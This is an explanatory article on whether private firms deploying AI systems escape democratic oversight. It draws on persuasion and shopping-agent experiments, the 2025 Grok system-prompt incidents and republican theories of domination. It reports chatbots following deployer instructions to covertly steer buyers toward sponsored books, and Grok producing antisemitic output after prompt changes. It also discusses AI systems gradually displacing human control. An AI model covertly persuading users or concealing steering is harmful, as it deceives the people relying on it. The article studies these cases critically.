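# Democratic Oversight of AI Systems Deployed by Private Firms

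## Who decides how deployed AI systems behave

Democratic oversight of AI is the public's power, held directly or through institutions that answer to the public, to know about, authorise, contest and correct how an organisation uses an AI system. Private firms now build nearly all the leading AI models, and more than a billion people use them. These firms decide how a model behaves by default, which requests it refuses, who may use it and when to withdraw it. Critics argue that a firm releasing such a system without public oversight gains control over choices that belong to other people. Defenders of the current system reply that competition, customers' freedom to switch and ordinary law restrain the firms well enough.

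A model is the trained core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a firm adjusts by running the model on huge quantities of data. The system also includes the software, written instructions and working setting around the model. Deployment is when somebody puts the system to use on real people or real work, after training and in-house testing.

### Developers and deployers

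The developer of an AI system is the firm that builds and trains the model. The deployer is the firm or public body that uses the system on customers, employees or the public, and it is often a different organisation. Suppose a retail chain receives 4,000 applications for 50 jobs. The chain, as deployer, buys access to a language model from the developer, writes a page of instructions describing the staff it wants, and has the model rank the applicants. The applicants have no contract with the developer and may not know that software read their forms first.

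The chain and the developer both shape the ranking. The chain decided to screen by machine, set the criteria, and chose whether a person looks at the applications near the bottom. But its instructions leave most things unspecified. If they do not mention employment gaps, the model's treatment of a three-year gap depends on how the developer trained it, even if no one at the developer considered the issue. The developer also decides whether the model will refuse an instruction to mark down older applicants, and whether the model the chain tested in March is still ranking applicants in September.

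Choices about how an AI system behaves can look like engineering when they are closer to policy. The Knight Institute's essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a tool that estimates, from employment history and demographic details, who will succeed as a teacher. Its builders may set it to keep false positives rare (people it recommends who then teach badly) and accept a higher rate of false negatives (people it passes over who would have taught well). That setting protects schools but rejects more good applicants, and the opposite setting would do the reverse. The essay therefore defines an AI system, at least in civic settings, as "a sociotechnical embodiment of public policy". A shop's hiring tool is not public policy in the way that a state school's is, but somebody still has to make the same trade-off between errors.

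One firm can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI builds models and runs ChatGPT, and Google builds the Gemini models and runs the Gemini app. Firms also use different terms. *Claude's new constitution* distinguishes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from the "operators" who build products on them and from the end users of those products. OpenAI calls such operators "developers", so the "developer" in its documents is usually a deployer.

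### What a developer decides at release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how it will behave by default, what it will refuse, who may use it, what they will pay and which safety tests it must pass first. Decisions about changing the model and withdrawing it come after the release.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, sets some root-level rules that users and deployers cannot override, along with defaults that apply unless they instruct otherwise. OpenAI accepts that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. For example, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb because a hard rule forbids it, but it should generally agree to write a "roast",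 a string of comic insults, because the user's request overrides a default against abuse. OpenAI says it aims to "maximize user freedom and developer control within safety constraints". People can therefore adjust much of the model's behaviour if they know they can and take the trouble, but OpenAI decides which parts are adjustable.

Developers cannot make a model follow a rule just by writing it down, but they can shape its behaviour in several ways. *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* (Frazier, 2026) mentions the selection of training data and the choice of architecture, or the model's internal design. Anthropic's constitution, a long document on the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, is a newer method. Anthropic can add narrower guidelines under it, on topics such as medical advice or cybersecurity requests, and these may affect how fully or cautiously Claude answers a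 question about a drug dose.

Google made three decisions about access to its Gemini models in less than three weeks in October 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 9 October free accounts lost two of their three models and kept only the lightest, and that Google gave no reason in its help documentation. Four days later the company released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, which among consumers only paid subscribers could use. On 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which was stronger again, and at first restricted it to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Google may have had good reasons for all three decisions, since large models are expensive to run and a model that helps defenders may also help attackers. But free users who depended on one of the lost models had to pay, move to another firm or make do with the lightest model.

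A developer can easily change or switch off a model for every customer at once when the model runs only on the developer's own servers. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 45 were released through an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the developer's machines. The developer cannot change or withdraw copies of an open-weight model in this way, because anybody can download its parameters and run it themselves. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release.

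Developers also have wide discretion, within any legal limits, over which tests a new model must pass and what score counts as passing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now creating the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. No agency oversees the AI firms' version, and Austin thinks one is unlikely to.

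### The four powers of democratic oversight

In the hiring example, the power to know would let applicants, journalists and regulators find out that the chain uses a ranking system, what data goes into it and how it performed in tests. The power to authorise would let somebody answerable to the public block the system or attach conditions before the chain starts using it. The power to contest would let a rejected applicant take the ranking to a person who can reverse it. The power to correct or punish lies with bodies such as courts and regulators, which can order either firm to change the system, switch it off or pay compensation.

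These powers depend on each other. An applicant who does not know that software ranked her cannot contest the ranking, and a complaint has no effect unless a court or regulator can act on it. Oversight in this sense allows a legislature to set rules in advance and an agency to apply them without a public vote on every product, so long as voters can eventually remove the people responsible.

*AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026), an opinion piece by the founder of a project on decentralised digital infrastructure, proposes a small-scale form of oversight. Before signing an AI contract, a school board or public agency would explain in plain language which data the system will use, who will have access to them and who has the authority to halt the system when it fails. The people affected would then have time to question the terms, and the public body would explain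 which of their concerns changed the agreement. This procedure depends on the buyer being a public body, because a retail chain buying the same software has no public meeting where the people affected could raise concerns.

Transparency is not enough for oversight, because a developer that published everything about its model would give the public only the power to know. Anthropic publishes its constitution and commits to reporting, in the documents that accompany its models, where Claude's behaviour departs from it. A reader who disagrees with a passage can write to the company or stop using Claude, but cannot require a change. Developers also publish far from everything. Of the 95 models in the Stanford count, 80 were released without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, the quantity of training data or the training time of several of their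 largest models.

Technical safety, which concerns whether a system does what its makers intend and avoids causing harm, is a separate matter. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", which is a technical shortfall. Even if Anthropic's engineers closed that gap completely, Anthropic would still have chosen the ideals. A system could also malfunction badly even if a parliament had approved every rule it was meant to follow.

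Firms can also build institutions that resemble public ones. The Knight Institute essay gives the example of Facebook's so-called Supreme Court, the board the company set up to review its decisions about users' posts. Such a board lets people contest decisions, but on terms the company wrote. The essay expresses respect for some of the board's members but doubts the legitimacy of "corporate simulacra operating beyond the shadow of democratically created law".

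Control by government officials can also fall short of democratic oversight. Austin describes a few weeks in September 2026 when President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI firms if they tried to slow development, then gathered their leaders at the White House to sign a voluntary accord on self-regulation. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, attended the signing and disclosed the next morning that the agency was already investigating several of the signatories. Voters had elected the president, but as Austin points out, none of these moves was based on legislation, an open procedure or a public vote, and a firm could not have worked out from published rules what the government would permit.

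### How many people this concerns

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%) listed in the Stanford HAI report. Academia produced one, collaborations between industry and academia produced five, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. The figures come from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for technical advance, historical significance or frequent citation. The list is not exhaustive, and the figures do not measure how many people each model reaches.

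The firms' own figures are the best available on how many people use these systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. The two figures cannot be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both. Each exceeds the population of any country except India and China.

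Surveys suggest that the public is not content with AI despite using it widely, at least in the United States. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent said that AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities in both parties said "too quickly" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

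Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four American adults uses a chatbot every day, while majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025. People use a tool because it is handy or because their employer expects it, and neither reason means they approve of the firm that sets the tool's rules.

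However, the polls do not amount to a mandate for regulators. Respondents can say that AI should slow down without giving anything up, and the question about pace does not specify who should slow it down. In the same AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Many Americans evidently want somebody to keep AI under control but have little faith in the politicians who would have to do it.

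### The two arguments

According to the transfer argument, deploying AI systems without public oversight shifts control over people's choices to the builders of the most capable systems. Whoever sets the defaults, refusals and terms of a widely used system limits the options its users choose from, and most users seldom look for others. As the systems improve, people delegate more of their reading, hiring and planning to them, so these limits affect more of their choices. The public did not appoint the people who set the limits and has few ways to contest them. If these premises hold, the firm gains control over other people's choices even if it never sought it and every user signed up freely. Daly writes that people pick freely from what a screen offers them but have "very little influence over who decides which options appear there". Supporters of the argument want those who hold this control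 to be accountable to the people subject to it.

On the market view, developers choose their chatbots' default behaviour under pressure from users who can switch to a rival. A chatbot that refuses reasonable requests or costs too much loses users, and those who stay can complain; economists call these responses exit and voice. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Users can also often change defaults they dislike, and AI firms are subject to contract, negligence, discrimination and consumer protection law like any others. Supporters of this view argue that requiring public approval as well would delay useful products and favour large firms that can afford the paperwork. It would also give officials a say in what a chatbot may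 tell people, which supporters fear more than a firm's defaults because it is far easier to stop using a firm's product than to change governments.

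## The argument that unsupervised deployment transfers control over choices

The transfer argument has five premises:

1. Deployed AI systems shape what people see, what others offer them and what they may do.
2. The developer sets how the systems do this.
3. The people affected can seldom see or change the settings.
4. People and organisations give more decisions to more capable systems.
5. Without public oversight, nobody else can revise the settings.

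If all five hold, a firm that deploys a system without public oversight gains control over other people's choices, and the firms with the most capable systems gain the most. The argument would apply even to a firm whose settings were all sensible, though whether such a firm would be doing anything wrong is a separate question.

The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They asked whether society should let machines fill its information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs and risk the loss of control of civilisation, and wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". More than 30,000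 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. The letter contained little supporting argument, but philosophers and legal scholars had already developed much of the argument in work on search engines, social media and government software.

### How a system's settings become power over people

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, explains how software gives some people power over others. In his example, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can make his life better or worse directly, change his options, or change what he believes and wants. Organisations now do all three with automated systems. A lender's model that rejects an application leaves the applicant worse off, an image generator that blocks images of a celebrity's face removes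 an option, and a search engine's ranking affects what people believe about vaccines.

Lazar applies the same analysis to the safety training of chatbots. Developers describe this training as aligning a model with human values. Lazar partly agrees but adds that "it also results in using the model to govern users", because people who type a forbidden request find that the option is unavailable.

The amount of power depends on what Lazar calls its degree (how strongly the holder can affect a person), scope (how much of that person's life the effects cover) and concentration (how many people are subject to them). In an earlier article, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022), he argues that computing increases all three because it lets fewer people affect more people, more strongly and in more of their choices.

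People can break a law and risk the penalty, but software that carries a conversation or a sale can make the forbidden act impossible. Laws, customs and languages also change slowly and only with many people's cooperation, but the head of a technology company can change how its systems treat billions of people without anybody else's agreement. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts. Many people may have welcomed that decision. Lazar does not regard power as bad in itself, but wants its holders to justify it, though not necessarily to give it up.

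Small effects on many people can add up to a great deal of power. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who could shift each voter's leaning by a fraction of a per cent might decide the result while having almost no power over any single voter.

Suppose a million people ask an AI assistant to help them choose between two loans, and half of them take loan A. The developer then changes how the assistant ranks loans, and the share taking A rises to 60%. One decision that no borrower saw has moved 100,000 choices from loan B to loan A. If A costs £300 more than B, those 100,000 borrowers together pay an extra £30 million. Every borrower was still free to pick B. Nobody can tell which of A's 600,000 borrowers would have chosen differently under the old ranking, so no individual borrower has an obvious complaint.

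Critics of the argument reply that supermarkets influence choices by putting profitable brands at eye level, and newspapers by choosing their front pages, without controlling anybody. This is fair for each borrower, because a ten-point change in her chance of picking A still leaves the choice mostly to her. It is less convincing for the million borrowers as a group. A lender would pay for the total number who pick A, and a developer that knows the effect of its ranking can predict that number closely and raise or lower it at will.

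So "control" in the transfer argument has to mean control over the pattern of choices in a population. The degree of control depends on how large and reliable the effects are.

### How far AI systems move people's opinions and purchases

The largest experiment on the subject concerns political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statements again. The researchers used 707 issues and measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

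The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 points for the August 2024 version. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size, so the likely cause is post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text. When they compared the versions directly, the gap was 3.5 points. Their fitted curve predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, for a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest models of the time.

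OpenAI may not have intended to make GPT-4o more persuasive, but a routine kind of update increased its persuasiveness more than an enormous increase in scale would be expected to. The share of its claims that were accurate also fell by about 12.5 percentage points. When researchers followed up with participants a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

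These figures measure how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade, and ordinary chatbots do not spend their conversations arguing for a chosen policy. The participants were paid volunteers who talked about politics for nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through such discussions outside a survey, which they consider perhaps the most important limit on their results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers' training decisions change how much influence a model could have, but it provides little evidence about how much chatbots influence politics today.

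Shopping is closer to everyday use. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, which they would receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

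| What the participants used | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Chance alone would give about 20%. The difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant, so listing a book first did little on its own. Persuasion in conversation produced nearly three times the search page's rate. In the invented loan example, an assistant that talks borrowers into loan A could therefore easily produce a ten-point shift, but merely reordering the two loans might not sway people who read the list and decide for themselves.

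Defenders of the market can point to another result of the same study. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between people the chatbot had persuaded and people it had not. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five points in the groups that had faced persuasion. This suggests that most people were as content with a book the chatbot had pushed as with any other. But a free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and someone steered into an expensive loan might be content only because she never learns what the alternative would have cost.

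### What AI agents choose when people leave the choice to them

Position matters much more when the AI system makes the purchase itself. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test AI agents, which carry out tasks for users instead of only giving advice. Each agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The researchers used eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines. For each kind, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure how much each feature affected the choice.

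The three main models in the study chose differently from the same set of products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

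Allouah and colleagues summarised these effects with a conditional logit model, a standard way of estimating how features affect a choice among several options. Each feature has a coefficient, β, and adding the feature changes the odds of a purchase as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^β

For a product that an agent buys 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label, by which the shop endorses a product, raised the chance of a purchase to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.9% with GPT-4.1. The label's coefficient for Gemini was 1.897, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.897, or about 6.67, and so raises them from 0.111 to 0.741. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered the chance with all three models.

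In the loan example, a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.41 in the formula. The coefficient for being in the top row was 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If agents chose loans as they chose staplers, which is a big assumption, moving loan A to the top row would raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%, 74% and 59% respectively.

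The mock shop was simple, with no detailed product pages, and the agents had only a general instruction to use their judgement. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a later paper on shopping agents, cautions that the product a model selects does not reveal how much the buyer benefits. An agent that favours the top row may still buy a good stapler. Still, the experiment establishes that the choice of model, which users may make for unrelated reasons, affects what they buy.

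### How far the developer sets the behaviour

During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google released the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and phased out the preview. The researchers reran some of their tests with the same products. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of its share of purchases and a Kenmore machine lost nearly 26, although the shop had changed nothing. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the finished version favoured those in the top row. An update by a company the sellers had no dealings with would have caused a sudden collapse in demand for their products.

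The premise that developers set how their systems behave is true only in a weak sense. A developer's decisions determine the behaviour, but the developer may not have chosen that behaviour or even know about it. Google, for example, presumably had no view on which fitness watch its model should buy.

The 2025 changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot, were more deliberate. Grok publicly answers users on the social network X. It follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. In February 2025, users found a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects.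 xAI said an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and began publishing its prompts.

In early July xAI itself added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It attributed the behaviour to a change in the surrounding code that had been live for 16 hours.

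These incidents are strong evidence that a developer can change how its system treats all users at once, with a few lines of text and without their agreement. They also suggest that power inside a firm may lie with whoever has access to the prompt, since xAI twice blamed people acting without permission. Users noticed these changes because the results were so odd, but they might never have noticed an instruction to describe one company's loans slightly more favorably.

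Developers also decide who gets access to a model. Google, for example, decided to restrict Gemini 4 Carbon at first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Some models may never leave the company that built them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report for the news site Axios that staff at both companies doubt whether some of their unreleased models can ever safely go on sale.

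There is a good case for selective release, since giving defenders early access may protect everybody. But the developer still decides who counts as trustworthy, and the organisations it picks gain an advantage over those it leaves out. When a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, people outside the firm cannot judge whether its caution is justified, and the firm can still use the model for its own work.

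Other parties also influence how these systems behave. In the book experiment, the researchers took the position of a deployer and gave the instruction to push sponsored titles. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than giving it a basic instruction to persuade. Sellers can influence agents too. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description, that product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the model, although three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference.

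People and firms without the most capable models can also build persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised its effect on opinion from about six points to nine, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anybody with modest resources could do the same, and Llama's developer could not stop them.

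The developer sets the starting point and outer limits of a system's behaviour, and deployers and sellers work within them. Those limits matter a good deal. In the book experiment, all five models, each from a different developer, followed an instruction to steer customers, and hiding the attempt made it harder to detect. The developers could have trained their models to refuse, as they train them to refuse to help with bombs.

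### Whether people can see and change the settings

Few readers in the book experiment noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Afterwards, 22% reported any bias, compared with 15% when the chatbot also tried to hide the persuasion. Participants who were given a warning and labels on sponsored books were still poor at naming the books the chatbot had favoured, and they chose sponsored books nearly as often as people without labels.

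A common defence of AI systems is that a tool leaves its user in charge. The shopping experiments partly support this defence. The newest models almost never failed when the researchers specified a budget, a colour or a brand. The agents also put price first when told to. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 10% price cut raised the odds of a purchase by about 20% without this instruction and by 81% with it. The instruction also nearly eliminated the advantage of the "Overall Pick" label.

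But telling an agent to ignore a product's position was much less effective. It made no significant difference with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it weakened Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row without removing it. Users can control only what they know to ask for and what the model's training lets them change. Most shoppers would not think to give this instruction, and it would have little effect for those who did.

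Published rules such as xAI's prompts, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution help only in part, because none of them would reveal that a model tends to choose items in the middle of the top row. The developer may not know about this tendency either, since nobody wrote it down. Outsiders can find it by testing, as Allouah and colleagues did. They suggest public dashboards showing how each model responds to position, price and endorsements. People can seldom see the settings partly because there has been little testing so far, and that could change.

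Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University describes a further obstacle in *Public Actors Without Public Values* (Taylor, 2021). She argues that firms increasingly act on whole populations while governments still treat them as ordinary businesses with secrets to protect. In 2019 the British government gave Amazon access to National Health Service material so that its Alexa devices could answer health questions. The Department of Health withheld parts of the contract from the public because disclosure might "prejudice the commercial interests of Amazon". The same year, Frontex, the European Union's border agency, received a request for documents on its projects to predict migration from large data sets. It found 28 and refused to release 27, again citing commercial interests.

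Taylor also questions how much people's agreement to a firm's terms is worth. She borrows the philosopher Jean Hampton's distinction between going along with an authority because there is no reasonable alternative and endorsing it as right. People who click "I agree" are often just going along. Taylor cites US research in which people kept using technology firms' services out of resignation, believing that nothing they did would make a difference.

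### Why more capable systems get more decisions

People have good reasons to hand more decisions to better systems. When Allouah and colleagues had agents choose between identical products, one of which was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and newer models did much better. People will use an agent more if it wastes their money less often.

The change has gone furthest in software. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026). Consumers have been slower to change. Salvi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which 30% to 45% of American consumers used generative AI to research products, and roughly 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

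When a user delegates a task to an AI system, the system gains control only over the choices that the user's instructions leave open. A programmer who specifies exactly what a piece of code must do, and tests the result, gives up very little control even if a model writes every line. Better models follow instructions more closely, which reduces their discretion within each task, but they also take on longer and vaguer tasks, such as "find me a good loan", which increases it. Which effect is larger will vary by use, so the premise that unsupervised deployment transfers control holds more firmly for open-ended requests than for exact ones.

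Human advisers also have discretion. If thousands of bank clerks advised a million borrowers, some of the advice would be bad, but the clerks' errors and prejudices would partly cancel out. A single model advising all those borrowers would slant its advice the same way every time, and that slant can change for all of them overnight.

### Who else could revise the settings

The claim that nobody else can revise the settings is too strong. Deployers rewrite their instructions, users adjust defaults or switch to a rival, and xAI changed Grok quickly once the public complained. A more defensible claim is that, without public oversight, nobody who answers to the people affected can require a change. xAI chose to reverse its changes to Grok, and its users could not have forced it to.

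The best evidence for this version in Taylor's article comes from South Africa, where the government hired Cash Paymaster Services to distribute welfare payments electronically. The firm became the only provider able to do the work, and it used recipients' data to sell them products and services from its sister companies, with the charges taken directly from their welfare accounts. Opponents took the firm to court and proved corrupt practices, but it kept its contract because millions of people would otherwise have gone without their payments. The court had the legal authority to act but no practical way to use it. Public oversight can fail in the same way if it begins after people have come to depend on a system.

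Taylor concludes that obeying the law is not enough when a firm acts on the public at this scale, and that the more a firm's activities resemble a state's, the more the public should demand of it. In her view, business ethics and private law did not develop to answer the political question of who may act on a population.

Mei and Broyde make a similar argument about American law in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025). Private firms design systems that allocate welfare, process immigration claims and regulate access to housing, often without a legislative vote. The people subject to these systems cannot refuse them, and can invoke their legal rights only after the harm has occurred. Mei and Broyde argue that such decisions are acts of rule, which the people subject to them must authorise through representative institutions.

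Their case is strongest where a government uses the system, since the state's authority already rests on public consent. It applies less easily to a chatbot that helps someone choose a book. Taylor's examples also mostly involve states or services that are hard to avoid. Both works therefore support the transfer argument better for systems people cannot realistically refuse than for the many AI products they can.

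### Whether control passes to the firm or to the AI

Developers do not fully control their models. xAI instructed its chatbot Grok to make politically incorrect claims that were well supported by evidence, and Grok praised Hitler. If developers cannot reliably decide what their systems do, deployment may cause people to lose control over their choices without developers gaining it.

Lazar thinks that both things can happen at once. He argues that an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its designers and deployers cannot foresee and control, though he does not think this makes the system conscious or morally responsible. His example is a training method that Anthropic introduced for Claude. One copy of the model writes pairs of answers to many requests, and another copy ranks each pair against a written list of principles. The developer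 then trains the model towards the higher-ranked answers. Anthropic chose the principles, but Claude's first list contained overlapping and conflicting ones with no order of priority, so the model did most of the interpreting of what they meant for a particular user.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control altogether, even without a sudden takeover by machines. As AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government, voting and consumer choice may become less effective, and institutions that no longer need people's work may have less reason to serve them. The firms that built the AI systems could lose influence too.

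AI leaders quarrelled publicly over this second danger in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

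Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei replied the day the Axios article appeared that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" as marketing while building much the same products as everybody else.

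Amodei's distinction is useful, but it does not settle who controls a task once an AI system performs it. A hospital might let an AI system decide which patients get intensive-care beds, which is a life-critical task. If the developer can change how much weight the system gives to a patient's age, control over who gets a bed passes from patients and voters to the developer. If neither the doctors nor the developer can predict the system's decisions or safely overrule them, that control passes to the system.

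"Human control" is ambiguous in the same way. An AI system that obeyed its developer perfectly would be under human control, specifically the control of the company's executives. Wang and Altman objected to handing control to machines, which leaves open how much control their own companies should have. Amodei mentioned democratic processes, but Anthropic still decides for itself what Claude's constitution contains.

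The objection that developers lack full control therefore weakens the claim that firms gain whatever power the public loses. But it does not help the people subject to the systems, who have even less control than the developers. It also affects the remedy, because a court or regulator's order to change how a system allocates hospital beds will achieve little if the firm does not know how to make the change.

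## Whether unaccountable power is wrong even when it is used well

Suppose an AI developer gained the control that the transfer argument describes and used it well. Its assistant would recommend the cheapest suitable loan, rank job applicants fairly and refuse only what almost everyone would want it to refuse. If bad settings were the only problem with unsupervised deployment, nobody would have a complaint. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, think people would still have a complaint because their choices would depend on the firm's goodwill.

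### Pettit's conditions for domination

Philip Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, set out three conditions under which one party dominates another:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so with impunity and at will.
3. It can do so in certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

None of these conditions requires actual interference. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares choices to doors. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that people are free when the doors are open, including doors they have no wish to use. If only the doors they wished to use counted, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to shut the doors.

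An AI developer can interfere with people's choices. For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, attaching a cost to it and misrepresenting it. A developer can remove an option by making a model refuse a request, attach a cost by moving a feature to a paid plan, and misrepresent an option by training an assistant to describe a loan misleadingly.

However, Pettit's 1996 article limits interference to more or less intentional attempts to make somebody's choices worse. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat, which spoils the other passenger's plan without wronging her. By this standard, Google did not interfere with anybody when an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash happened to change which fitness watch the model bought. Many of the effects researchers have measured may be accidents of this kind.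 They matter to Pettit's argument mainly as evidence of what a developer could do on purpose.

Developers can also act at will, since they need nobody's permission to edit a prompt or release an update. It is less clear whether they can do so with impunity. xAI, for example, backed down after Grok praised Hitler. Pettit's 2024 definition suits such cases better because it treats domination as a matter of degree, and domination is greater when interfering is easier and safer. Quiet steering is much safer for a firm than open extremism, since few readers in the book experiment noticed the steering.

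Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, association and movement, and the freedom to change jobs. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A model that screens job applicants or limits what a campaigner can write affects basic liberties, while one that recommends e-books mostly does not.

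### A baker, a generous developer and two identical assistants

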